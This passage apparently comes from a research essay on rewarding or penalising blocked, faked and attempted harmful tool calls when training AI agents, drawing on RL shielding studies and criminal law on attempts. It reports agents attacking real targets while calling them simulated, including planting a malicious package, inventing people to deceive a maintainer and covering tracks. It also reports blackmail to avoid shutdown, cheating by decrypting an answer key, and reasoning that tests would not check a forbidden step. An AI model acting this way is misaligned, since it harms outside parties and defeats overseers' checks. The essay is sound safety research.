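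Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that training and running an agent with a filter does not reduce its final performance if the filter permits enough of the safe actions.

### Counting attempts while the block stays on

A researcher can also estimate what an agent would do without a block by counting how often the block intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues did this when they compared learning tuples, which are different ways to record an action that a safety check has changed. They trained five algorithms, with ten random seeds each, on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. They based their conclusions mainly on the quadrotor. Besides the reward, they measured the intervention rate, the share of steps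 in an episode on which the safety check changed the action.

The adaption penalty, which records the proposed action and subtracts reward for it, gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate. This was true whether the check replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or the nearest safe one. Agents with this penalty also earned more than the average agent trained with no safety check. A constant penalty was enough, though Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

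Results for the other tuples depended on the type of check. Learning from the executed action helped when the check moved an action to the nearest safe one, and hurt when the check replaced it entirely. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change. A replacement may be an action the current policy would rarely choose, which is a particular problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO. This result supports training a language model on the calls it wrote instead of on substitutes.

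The intervention rate is an indirect measure because it counts attempts only in situations the agent reaches with the check on. Once the check is removed, the agent may reach other situations and behave differently there, as the drone did.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, compared an attempt penalty with a consequence penalty. They trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent for the attempt. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over for the rest of training.

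For comparison, other agents started under the same human supervision but then had no block. They lost reward only when they caused a catastrophe, and in Pong and Road Runner the loss was larger than anything they could gain from the game. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no supervision, which caused more than ten thousand in each game, but they never stopped entirely. The blocked agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the blocking classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 50. An earlier version of the classifier failed when the agent found ways to die that it didn't recognize.

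The blocked agents also kept attempting catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent did so after it had mastered the game, to estimate what would happen if they turned off the blocking.

| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode while learning continues | Attempts per episode with learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
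| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The ordinary agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it has learned because later training overwrites it. Once the agent rarely goes near the danger zone, it is rarely penalized, but every update still changes the network slightly. In an ordinary Pong agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

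Forgetting affects both kinds of penalty, since both depend on the agent occasionally making the mistake. The result of a test without the block can therefore depend on when training stopped. The figures for agents that had stopped learning are more relevant to a model whose parameters stay fixed in use, but a developer could still freeze the model at a point when it has forgotten to avoid the mistake.

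Robotics researchers still use human interventions as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person takes over. The robot then doesn't have to treat the person's correction as the best possible action.

### Hiding the forbidden actions

A designer can also prevent an attempt by removing the option before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared this with a penalty in a simple strategy game. The agent directs a worker that gathers resources and carries them back to a base, earning a point for each pickup and each delivery. Most commands are invalid, for example because they address an empty square. On the largest map, only 2 of 576 squares usually hold a unit the agent can command.

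A *mask* sets the network's score for an invalid action to a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. It also stops the agent from learning about that action. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that are equally likely before one is masked. If the agent chooses a permitted action and earns a reward of 1, the update raises that action's score by 0.67 times the learning rate and lowers the scores of the other two permitted actions by 0.33 times the learning rate each. The masked action's score doesn't change.

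Agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with either a mask that blocked invalid commands or a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each one. The masked agents were then tested without the mask. A game lasted at most 200 steps, and 40 points counted as solving the task. The table shows averages over four training runs. Its penalty results are for the 0.01 penalty, which worked best on the smallest map.

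| Map | Points with a 0.01 penalty | Points with the mask | Points after removing the mask | Invalid units chosen per game after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The penalty taught the agents to avoid invalid commands. With a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1, they almost never chose an invalid unit on any map, but on the three larger maps they learned almost nothing else. No penalty produced an average score above one point there. On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 stopped the agent from scoring at all. Valid commands were so rare that the agent received hundreds of penalties before its first reward, which made it hard to learn which actions were worthwhile.

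Huang and Ontañón emphasize that agents trained with the mask could still do useful work without it. The last column matters more for safety. On the largest map, the agent chose an invalid unit on about three quarters of the steps once the mask was removed. This only wasted time in the game, but if each of those commands had deleted something, the 17 points would hardly have made up for the damage.

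Huang and Ontañón also tried applying the mask when the agent acts but ignoring it in the update. In the four-action example, rewarding a permitted action then lowers the masked action's score by 0.25, so the agent can learn to avoid the masked action without ever trying it. This method made training less stable, and they tested it only with the mask on.

### Removing the shield while the agent still learns

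The Snake and drone agents had to manage without the shield immediately, but the agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) continued learning after their shield was removed. They trained with REINFORCE in six grid worlds, where they could see only part of their surroundings and had to avoid traps, collisions or other robots. A shield hid the unsafe moves for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off all at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation. The table shows the number of violations averaged over the six worlds.

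| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Agents that began with a shield ended up safer than agents that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is that these worlds are very hard to learn without help. In one, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal about 1% of the time. The shield kept the agents safe long enough to find the goal, and afterwards they had a good route to follow. Unlike the agents in Snake, these agents also kept learning after the shield was removed, so they could still be penalized for real violations.

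The gradual change had a much larger effect than the head start. Carr and colleagues designed it so that the agent would sometimes lose reward for a move the shield would have stopped, while the shield still protected it most of the time. Langlois and Everitt's analysis of Q-learning produced a related condition, that a supervisor must sometimes let an action through for the agent to learn its true value. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, 27 violations were enough on average. Those violations would do no damage in a sandbox that runs commands in a throwaway copy.

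Agents that face real consequences during training don't always learn to act safely. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that penalties of up to 1,000 for real violations made agents safer but not reliably safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to cross a grid containing lava and earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

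A severe penalty can also stop an agent from doing anything. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. Most agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to stay where they were. A version that recorded each fatal move and blocked it from then on learned to reach the goal, because it could make each mistake only once. Shperberg and colleagues never removed this block, so the result doesn't show whether the agent itself had learned to avoid the lava.

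### What carries over to language-model agents

Unlike the Snake network, which started with no information that collisions were bad, a language model has trained on a great deal of text about lost databases and the value of backups before it issues its first tool call. It has usually also had some training to refuse harmful requests.

Recent tests show some of this caution. *RAIL Guard* (2026) ran agents built on four models through 400 scenarios each. Without a guard, they made an unsafe tool call in 10.6% of runs, ranging from 8.0% to 16.8% by model. In another condition, the agents received safety feedback and could revise their plans. They did so 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call, though with so few revisions the true rate could still be nearly 10%. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents without a guard carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and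 agents with the guard carried out none.

These studies switched guards on and off for models that had not trained behind them, so they measure the habits a model already has when it enters the sandbox. The game experiments instead tested how training behind a block affects an agent.

Könighofer and colleagues' explanation for their result probably matters less for language models. A Snake network has to learn from the rewards why a blocked direction is dangerous, but a language model can often tell from the command and the conversation what is wrong with a deletion. Penalizing one reckless deletion may make the model more careful about others. Shperberg and colleagues deliberately ruled out this kind of generalization by making each patch of lava a separate mistake.

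Prior knowledge helps less when the harm depends on a hidden fact. In the disk-space example, the model has learned that deleting someone's only backup is bad, but it can't tell whether this folder holds one. Training mostly affects whether it checks. If deleting before checking earns more reward, the model can learn to do that without losing what it learned about backups. This resembles Snake, where the agents trained behind a shield had no incentive to learn how much risk they could safely take.

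The kind of block also matters. The Snake shield and the masks removed options before the agent chose, so the agent could not attempt a blocked action. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is to take a tool off its list. The training update then contains no forbidden calls, so it may leave much of the model's original caution intact. A sandbox that accepts the call and returns an error lets the model learn that attempts bring little penalty, which could reduce that caution. This is a guess based on how the updates work, and the game experiments can't test it because their agents had no caution to begin with.

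A cautious model also produces fewer harmful attempts to use as training examples. In Pong, the agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, and a person could collect the 120 examples needed to train the classifier in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting 120 examples from this agent would take 110 days. Similarly, an attempt penalty rarely applies if the model rarely issues harmful calls in training, and the model may still issue them in situations that training didn't include.

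The tendency to do nothing seems to carry over. GLM-4.7-Flash stopped making useful tool calls after training with a version of Sha and colleagues' reward, much like the agents that stood still to avoid the lava.

A block that corrects every mistake makes a careful agent and a reckless one look alike. With the block on, the four Snake agents were within 19 wins of each other, and the drone that scored highest with its filter was one of the worst without it. This measurement problem may be the most transferable lesson, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows at the start. It would apply equally to a language model in a sandbox.

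## Faked success and agents that think nothing is real

When a sandbox fakes success, the agent receives a message that its deletion worked and carries on as if the folder were gone. The designer can then watch what it does next. It might empty the trash as well, or read a later message about a missing backup and have to decide whether to tell the user. Blocking the deletion hides these later steps because the agent changes course when it sees the error message. But faking success makes scoring harder. The folder is gone according to the transcript but still on the disk, so the reward depends on which of the two the grader checks.

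### Three ways to score a faked deletion

Suppose the sandbox in the disk-space example runs harmless deletions and fakes the harmful ones. The agent reads the same message in both cases and stops after one call.

A grader that reads only the transcript sees a completed task and no damage, so it awards 0.98. A harmless deletion also scores 0.98, so the risk *p* no longer affects the expected score. Deleting beats the safe route's 0.88 even if the folder certainly holds the backup. Blocking the deletion wastes one of the agent's calls, which is why the safe route scored higher on average above a risk of 0.83. With a faked success the agent loses nothing, so training reinforces the harmful habit.

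If the grader measures free space on the real disk, an agent whose deletion was faked fails the task and gets −0.02 for its one call. The expected reward for deleting is then 0.98 − *p*, the same as for executed harm, so deleting beats the safe route only when *p* is below 0.10. The two cases match only because failing the task happens to reduce the reward by as much as the harm penalty does. The agent loses reward because the call did not work, and it can fix that without becoming more careful about backups. If the sandbox fakes the reply to the deletion but reports free space correctly, the agent can use a second call to check the disk. A harmless deletion then earns 0.96. After a faked one, the agent takes the safe route and earns 0.84 for eight calls in total. The expected reward is 0.96 − 0.12*p*, which beats taking the safe route from the start whenever *p* is below 0.67. In effect,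 checking the disk makes the fake work like a block that takes two calls to detect. On a real computer, the agent would delete the backup, confirm that the disk has space and finish.

The designer can also penalize the simulated harm as if it were real. A faked deletion of the backup then earns 1 − 0.02 − 1 = −0.02, and the threshold is again 0.10. This time the agent loses reward for the right reason, and checking the disk afterward doesn't help it.

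| How the grader treats a faked deletion | Reward for that run | Deleting first pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the reported success | 0.98 | Pays at any risk |
| Measures the real disk, and the agent doesn't check | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Measures the real disk, and the agent checks and starts again | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Penalizes the simulated harm by 1 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

A penalty for simulated harm is strictly an attempt penalty, since nothing was destroyed, but the grader sets it by working out what the action would have caused, and mistakes in that step change what the agent learns. If the grader overlooks a share *m* of the simulated harms, the risk below which the agent gains by deleting rises from 0.10 to 0.10 ÷ (1 − *m*). This threshold reaches 0.20 when the grader overlooks half of the harms, and when it overlooks more than 90%, the agent gains by deleting at any risk. False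 alarms matter at lower rates. If the grader wrongly reports damage in one harmless deletion out of ten, the agent gains nothing by deleting even a folder that is certain to be worthless.

### Simulated tools

Having a language model invent the consequences goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test agents on risky tools without building the tools. GPT-4 received a description of each tool, the agent's call and the history of the run, and wrote the reply the tool might have given. An adversarial version of the simulator steered the run toward situations where a mistake would do serious harm. Another GPT-4 evaluator then read the whole run and rated its safety. The benchmark had 36 tools and 144 test cases, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of them, according to the evaluator. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could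 have happened with real tools. That is good enough for finding problems to investigate, but it would make a poor training signal, because nearly a third of the penalties would punish failures that people did not judge realistic.

Newer environments, such as *SABER* and *Lumen-bench*, simulate less or keep better track of what they simulate. Anthropic audits its models with a system in which one model builds a scenario around another and tries to draw out bad behavior. The company has released a version of this system as Petri.

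A simulated harm leaves no damaged file to inspect, so the grader usually has to judge it by reading the agent's calls and the simulated replies. In an assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Most of these describe what the agent did, regardless of the result. That makes grading easier, because the grader doesn't have to estimate the damage to a fictional company.

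For an ordinary deletion, the consequences matter more. If nobody has specified the folder's contents beforehand, the simulator fills them in, perhaps after the deletion. A language model continuing a story about a reckless command may well generate a disaster, and the penalty then reflects how reckless the command looked. A designer can avoid this by fixing the contents in advance and giving them to both the simulator and the grader.

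The simulation can also contain signs that it isn't real. Anthropic mentions messages that are supposed to come from humans but read like the work of the language model that wrote them. It also warns that the rates of harmful behavior it measured are probably too high, because the auditing model, unlike a fixed environment, tries to provoke such behavior.

A grader that reads the agent's reasoning can be swayed by the agent's claims about what is real. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcript of a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A training grader that could be swayed in this way would stop penalizing simulated harm and start accepting the faked success, so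 the threshold of 0.10 would disappear.

### Being tested and being harmless

An agent that thinks its environment is fake may issue a destructive call without being willing to destroy anything real. If the grader penalizes the call anyway, the update makes such calls less likely in situations like the one where the agent made it, which was a sandbox. A model that can tell a sandbox from a real computer could then learn to be careful only in recognizable tests. If the grader excuses the call, the agent may learn that destruction is acceptable when nothing is real, and it will then do damage whenever it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

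In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model behaved differently depending on whether it said its situation was real. In one scenario, the model handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. Because the runs were grouped by what the model said, some other difference between them could have affected both the statement and the blackmail.

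Researchers have since tried to isolate the cause, with mixed results, as the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Part of the improvement they had measured after training against scheming may therefore have come from models noticing the test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being evaluated into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their behavior. In another 2026 experiment, models fine-tuned on invented documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so searching transcripts for such remarks will miss some of the effect.

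Knowing that it is being tested can also lead a model to cheat. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice over 1,266 problems on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. It gave up searching, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried and failed to do this another 16 times.

In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test. In 2026, Anthropic found the reverse in simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within the rules. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which was also newer. In every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated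 the computers as real but the people on them as bots or actors.

These findings may be compatible, because "this is a test" can mean different things in the two settings. In the blackmail scenario, it suggests that somebody is judging the model's behavior. In a hacking exercise, the model already knows that it is being tested and attacking is its assigned task, so the belief that matters is that the target is fake, which removes the main objection to attacking it. This is only one possible reading, since the models and tasks also differed. A further problem with the 2026 exercises, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the models that said the environment was fake were right.

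### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real targets. Some of these agents had mistaken their targets for simulations.

Most of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, after a review of 141,006 runs. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the security company Irregular, which built it, had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth case. OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular and a separate, larger one in its own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported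 a case in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

| Agent | What it took its targets to be |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Irregular's test) | Parts of a simulated internet, with occasional doubts |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Machines in a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise |
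| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise |
| OpenAI model (Irregular's test) | A website in the simulation |
| OpenAI's internal model (Hugging Face) | A real company, probably outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI's test) | Unclear |

In July, Anthropic said its incidents happened because Claude, which had been told it had no internet access, wrongly believed that whatever it reached was part of the exercise. The company called this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

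The Mythos 5 run was the main reason for the change. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real PyPI would be wrong, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. It never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed each tool result separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized this in its reasoning for only about 1%. It could recognize the evidence, but rarely did so during a task that the evidence would have required it to stop.

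The internal research model examined the question more carefully and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it wasn't. It classified 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a fresh copy of the model put the share at 66%. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

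Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, noted that the website and the users were real, and attacked anyway. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but it assumed in 87% of its reasoning steps that the machines belonged to the exercise. It had already tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times.

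OpenAI (2026) says that in the similar incident, one of its own models mistook a real website for part of the simulation, but it doesn't say how it established this. The claim deserves some caution, because Anthropic said much the same about its own models a week earlier and changed its mind after closer study.

No such mistake explains the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called their target a third party and the attack "arguably unauthorized", then continued. One agent paused over this until another posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The agents were wrong about the reward, however. Most already had the flag, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so they kept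 attacking for days with no chance of a better score. The tasks were also extremely hard, and 93% of those the agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

AISI's case is the hardest to interpret. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent seems to have known it was dealing with real people, but it might have done the same if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and says it can't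 be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The instructions left room for confusion. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet.

### Whether a different belief would have changed the action

To find out how much the models' beliefs mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts of its first three incidents and let the models continue from chosen points.

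| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Adds signs that the target is real | The model says the target may be real in 88% of continuations instead of 11%, but acts outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | States outright that the target is on the public internet | The model never uploads the package by its original route |
| Research model | Makes the real company look fictional | The model backs off in 0% of continuations instead of 5.5% |
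| Research model | Starts the model's reasoning with a statement that the target is real | The model backs off in 100%, against 14% with a neutral statement |
| Opus 4.7 | Adds a record showing an established business | The model acts against the target in 67% instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Adds a notice forbidding access | The model acts against the target in 23%, nearly always by reading only |

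The research model's beliefs about its target strongly affected its actions. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, and it responded to information about permission. Telling Mythos 5 that the target might be real made almost no difference. It stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

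When Mythos 5 admitted under questioning that there was some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. In 7% it stopped or did less. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that the operators would not read the answer (27%, against 13% otherwise). None of this proves that the model was lying. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity, but found only weak hints that it had doubts it didn't express.

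These experiments start in the middle of a run, after the model has committed to a plan, and that alone makes the model harder to stop. A reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to attack stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The same evidence might have had more effect at the beginning of the run.

The Mythos 5 results are a reason not to excuse a harmful call just because the agent said that nothing was real, since such statements had little to do with what the model did. A grader that waived the penalty for them would also reward the agent for writing them, and a faked deletion would again score 0.98.

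### What training may have contributed

Anthropic searched its training runs for the origin of this reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and justified them by saying the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes involved operating a website or an application where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model had no credit card, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that this was only a sandbox.

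The model was right that it was in a sandbox, and no real colleague lost money, so a penalty based strictly on consequences would not have punished the purchase. But Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A habit of ignoring simulated harm then becomes dangerous when the model mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

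The evidence that training rewarded the "nothing is real" excuse is weak. In the affected group of tasks, its frequency fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's behavior in the incident. A much more common excuse in the same training was that the tests would not check something. This excuse made up 42.1% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, compared with 0.5% for "nothing is real". In one example, the model decided that a forbidden step was acceptable because the grading looked only at the final state of the file, so agents can evidently work out that a reward depends on outcomes.

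OpenAI found clearer signs of a problem in one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks it may have carried over to the security tests.

Anthropic also has some evidence about a remedy, which is to make an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This penalizes attempts by withholding reward, since an agent that tries to get around the obstacle and fails earns nothing. Anthropic had a few such tasks ready for Mythos 5 but left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. That version also penalized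 unnecessary questions to the user, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

In a later experiment, it went back to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued with a wider range of these tasks. A grader scored the results for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the additional tasks about 2.8. These scores come from simulated scenarios, so some of the improvement could be limited to tests the model can recognize.

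## How criminal law treats attempts

Legislatures have had to decide how to treat people who try to commit a crime and fail, such as a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket or a poisoner whose victim leaves the drink untouched. A designer who scores blocked tool calls faces many of the same decisions. Three sets of rules cover the main options. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a draft in 1962, and many US states have adopted parts of it. England and Wales have the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Germany's rules are in sections 22 to 24 of its Criminal Code, and the University of Nottingham's *Attempt* has an English translation of sections 22 and 23.

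| | Model Penal Code | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an attempt begins | At a "substantial step" toward the crime | At an act that is "more than merely preparatory" | At a step that leads immediately to the crime, as the person pictures it |
| Attempts that could not have succeeded | Count | Count | Count, but a court may waive the penalty in cases of gross ignorance |
| Voluntary withdrawal | A full defense | No exemption | No penalty for the attempt |
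| Penalty compared with the completed crime | Same grade, except for the most serious crimes | Same maximum | May be lower |

### When preparation becomes an attempt

Under the Model Penal Code, conduct can count as a criminal attempt at an early stage. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a textbook passage, the Code's test depends on what the person has already done, whereas the older common law test depended on how much remained to be done. The reasoning is that someone who has taken a substantial step in a planned crime is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if the crime is still far off. To protect innocent people, the Code requires the step to be strong evidence of the criminal purpose. Its examples include lying in wait for the victim and scouting the place where the crime is planned.

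How much remains to be done is a poor test of whether a software agent has attempted harm, because an agent with a command line is always one call away from deleting the home directory, even while it does harmless work. The calls it has already made are better evidence. Every cleanup involves listing large files, so doing that isn't evidence of an attempt. Searching configuration files for someone else's access tokens, as one of Anthropic's agents did, has fewer innocent explanations.

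In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), the economist Steven Shavell discusses the uncertainty about whether early steps would have led to harm. Someone whom the police stop outside a drugstore with poison might never have used it, which is a reason to punish that person less than someone who has already poured it into a drink, or not at all. A court can't find out what would have happened next, but a sandbox designer often can by resuming the run from the same point many times. If the agent goes on to run a half-written deletion script in 90 of 100 continuations, writing it was a substantial step. If it does so in only three, the script was probably a draft. Resuming every doubtful run would take a lot of compute, but a designer could use a sample to decide which early steps deserve a penalty.

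German law always punishes attempts at serious crimes, meaning those with a minimum sentence of at least a year, but it punishes attempts at lesser crimes only where a statute says so. A training designer could similarly reserve the attempt penalty for calls that would do severe damage. Other blocked calls, such as those that run into a company's network restrictions while installing ordinary software, would then carry no penalty beyond the wasted step.

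### Calls that could never have worked

In 1982, Shivpuri agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs in England and pass the contents on for £1,000. Customs officers caught him with the packages, and he confessed that he had believed they held heroin or cannabis. A laboratory found only snuff or a similar harmless vegetable matter. Dealing in those packages could not have been a drug crime, but the courts convicted him of attempting one, and the House of Lords upheld the conviction in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986).

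The decision reversed one the same court had made a year earlier. In the earlier case, a woman had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen. The court had to assume that it wasn't, and it acquitted her because her act was "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge, who had written one of the two leading opinions for the acquittal, now said he had been wrong. He reasoned that any failed attempt is objectively innocent in this sense, because the intended crime did not take place. He gave the example of a man who stabs a bolster in a bed, which is attempted murder if he thinks the bolster is his enemy but not a crime if he knows what it is.

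If a sandbox blocks every harmful call, none of those calls can succeed, just as stabbing a bolster mistaken for a person cannot kill anyone. A designer who excuses calls that could not have succeeded therefore excuses every blocked call and penalizes only harm that actually occurs. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 rules out this excuse in English law by stating that a person may be guilty of an attempt even though the facts make the crime impossible.

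The rule has odd results. A man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, believing it to be someone else's, has attempted theft. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, accepted this in 1980 because it thought nobody would prosecute such a case. It had made the same prediction about a similar example, and the prosecution over the video recorder proved it wrong. An automated grader has less discretion than a prosecutor because it applies its rule to every run. If that rule covers an agent that deletes its own temporary files believing they are someone else's, the agent loses reward each time.

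Some attempts are hopeless by any standard, such as Shavell's example of sticking pins in a voodoo doll to kill an enemy. Such acts never cause harm, so there is no reason to deter them. Shooting a dummy that looks like the enemy is different, because shooting at things that look like people usually does cause harm. The German provision on gross ignorance covers cases like the doll. The Model Penal Code lets a court reduce or dismiss the charge when the conduct was inherently unlikely to succeed and neither the conduct nor the person is a danger to the public.

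A blocked deletion is like the dummy, because the same call would have worked on an ordinary computer. A call that would fail everywhere, such as one to a function that doesn't exist, is closer to the doll. But Shavell makes an exception for a person who would have turned to a gun when the doll failed, and that exception fits many agents, since most correct a malformed command after reading the error. Even if one run ends before the agent corrects the command, the same policy will probably write it correctly in another run. Exempting malformed deletions makes less sense in training than in court, because it would not reduce that policy's tendency to delete.

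### Stopping before a block and stopping because of one

Under the Model Penal Code, people who have begun an attempt escape liability if they abandon it completely and voluntarily. Abandonment isn't voluntary if they stop because they discover along the way that success is harder or getting caught is more likely. It isn't complete if they are only waiting for a better moment or switching to a similar victim.

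These conditions apply well to a log of tool calls. An agent that writes a deletion script, reads it over and deletes it without running it has withdrawn. An agent that takes the safe route after reading "permission denied" has stopped because success became harder, so it gets no credit under the Code. An agent that moves on to the next folder has only changed targets, so it gets no credit either. The grader can use the order of the calls to distinguish these cases, without knowing the agent's reasons.

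*Attempts and Renunciations* (2015), a law journal article, argues that withdrawing from an attempt should be a full defense even for people whose motives aren't moral. The law might still punish them for the risk they created by starting, though generally less severely. A designer could similarly waive the attempt penalty for an agent that withdraws but keep a small penalty for a dangerous first step. Otherwise, the agent could take such steps and then withdraw without any penalty.

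German law also exempts people who prevent the crime after setting it in motion. If the crime fails for some other reason, they are still exempt if they voluntarily and earnestly tried to prevent it. This rule fits an agent that tries to restore the files or warns the user after a faked deletion. Its efforts can't achieve anything, but the designer would want the same behavior after a real deletion.

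Forgiving such an agent completely would teach it to delete first and report afterward, and some deletions can't be undone. Shavell's analysis of self-reporting suggests a smaller incentive. If a violator has a 50% chance of having to pay $100, a fine of $49.99 for those who turn themselves in makes confessing slightly better than keeping quiet, and it deters the violation almost as well. In the disk-space example, a report to the user takes one call and reduces the agent's reward by 0.02. Lowering the penalty for simulated harm from 1 to 0.97 for agents that report it is therefore enough to make reporting worthwhile, and it deters the first deletion almost as strongly as before.

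### What punishing attempts adds to deterrence

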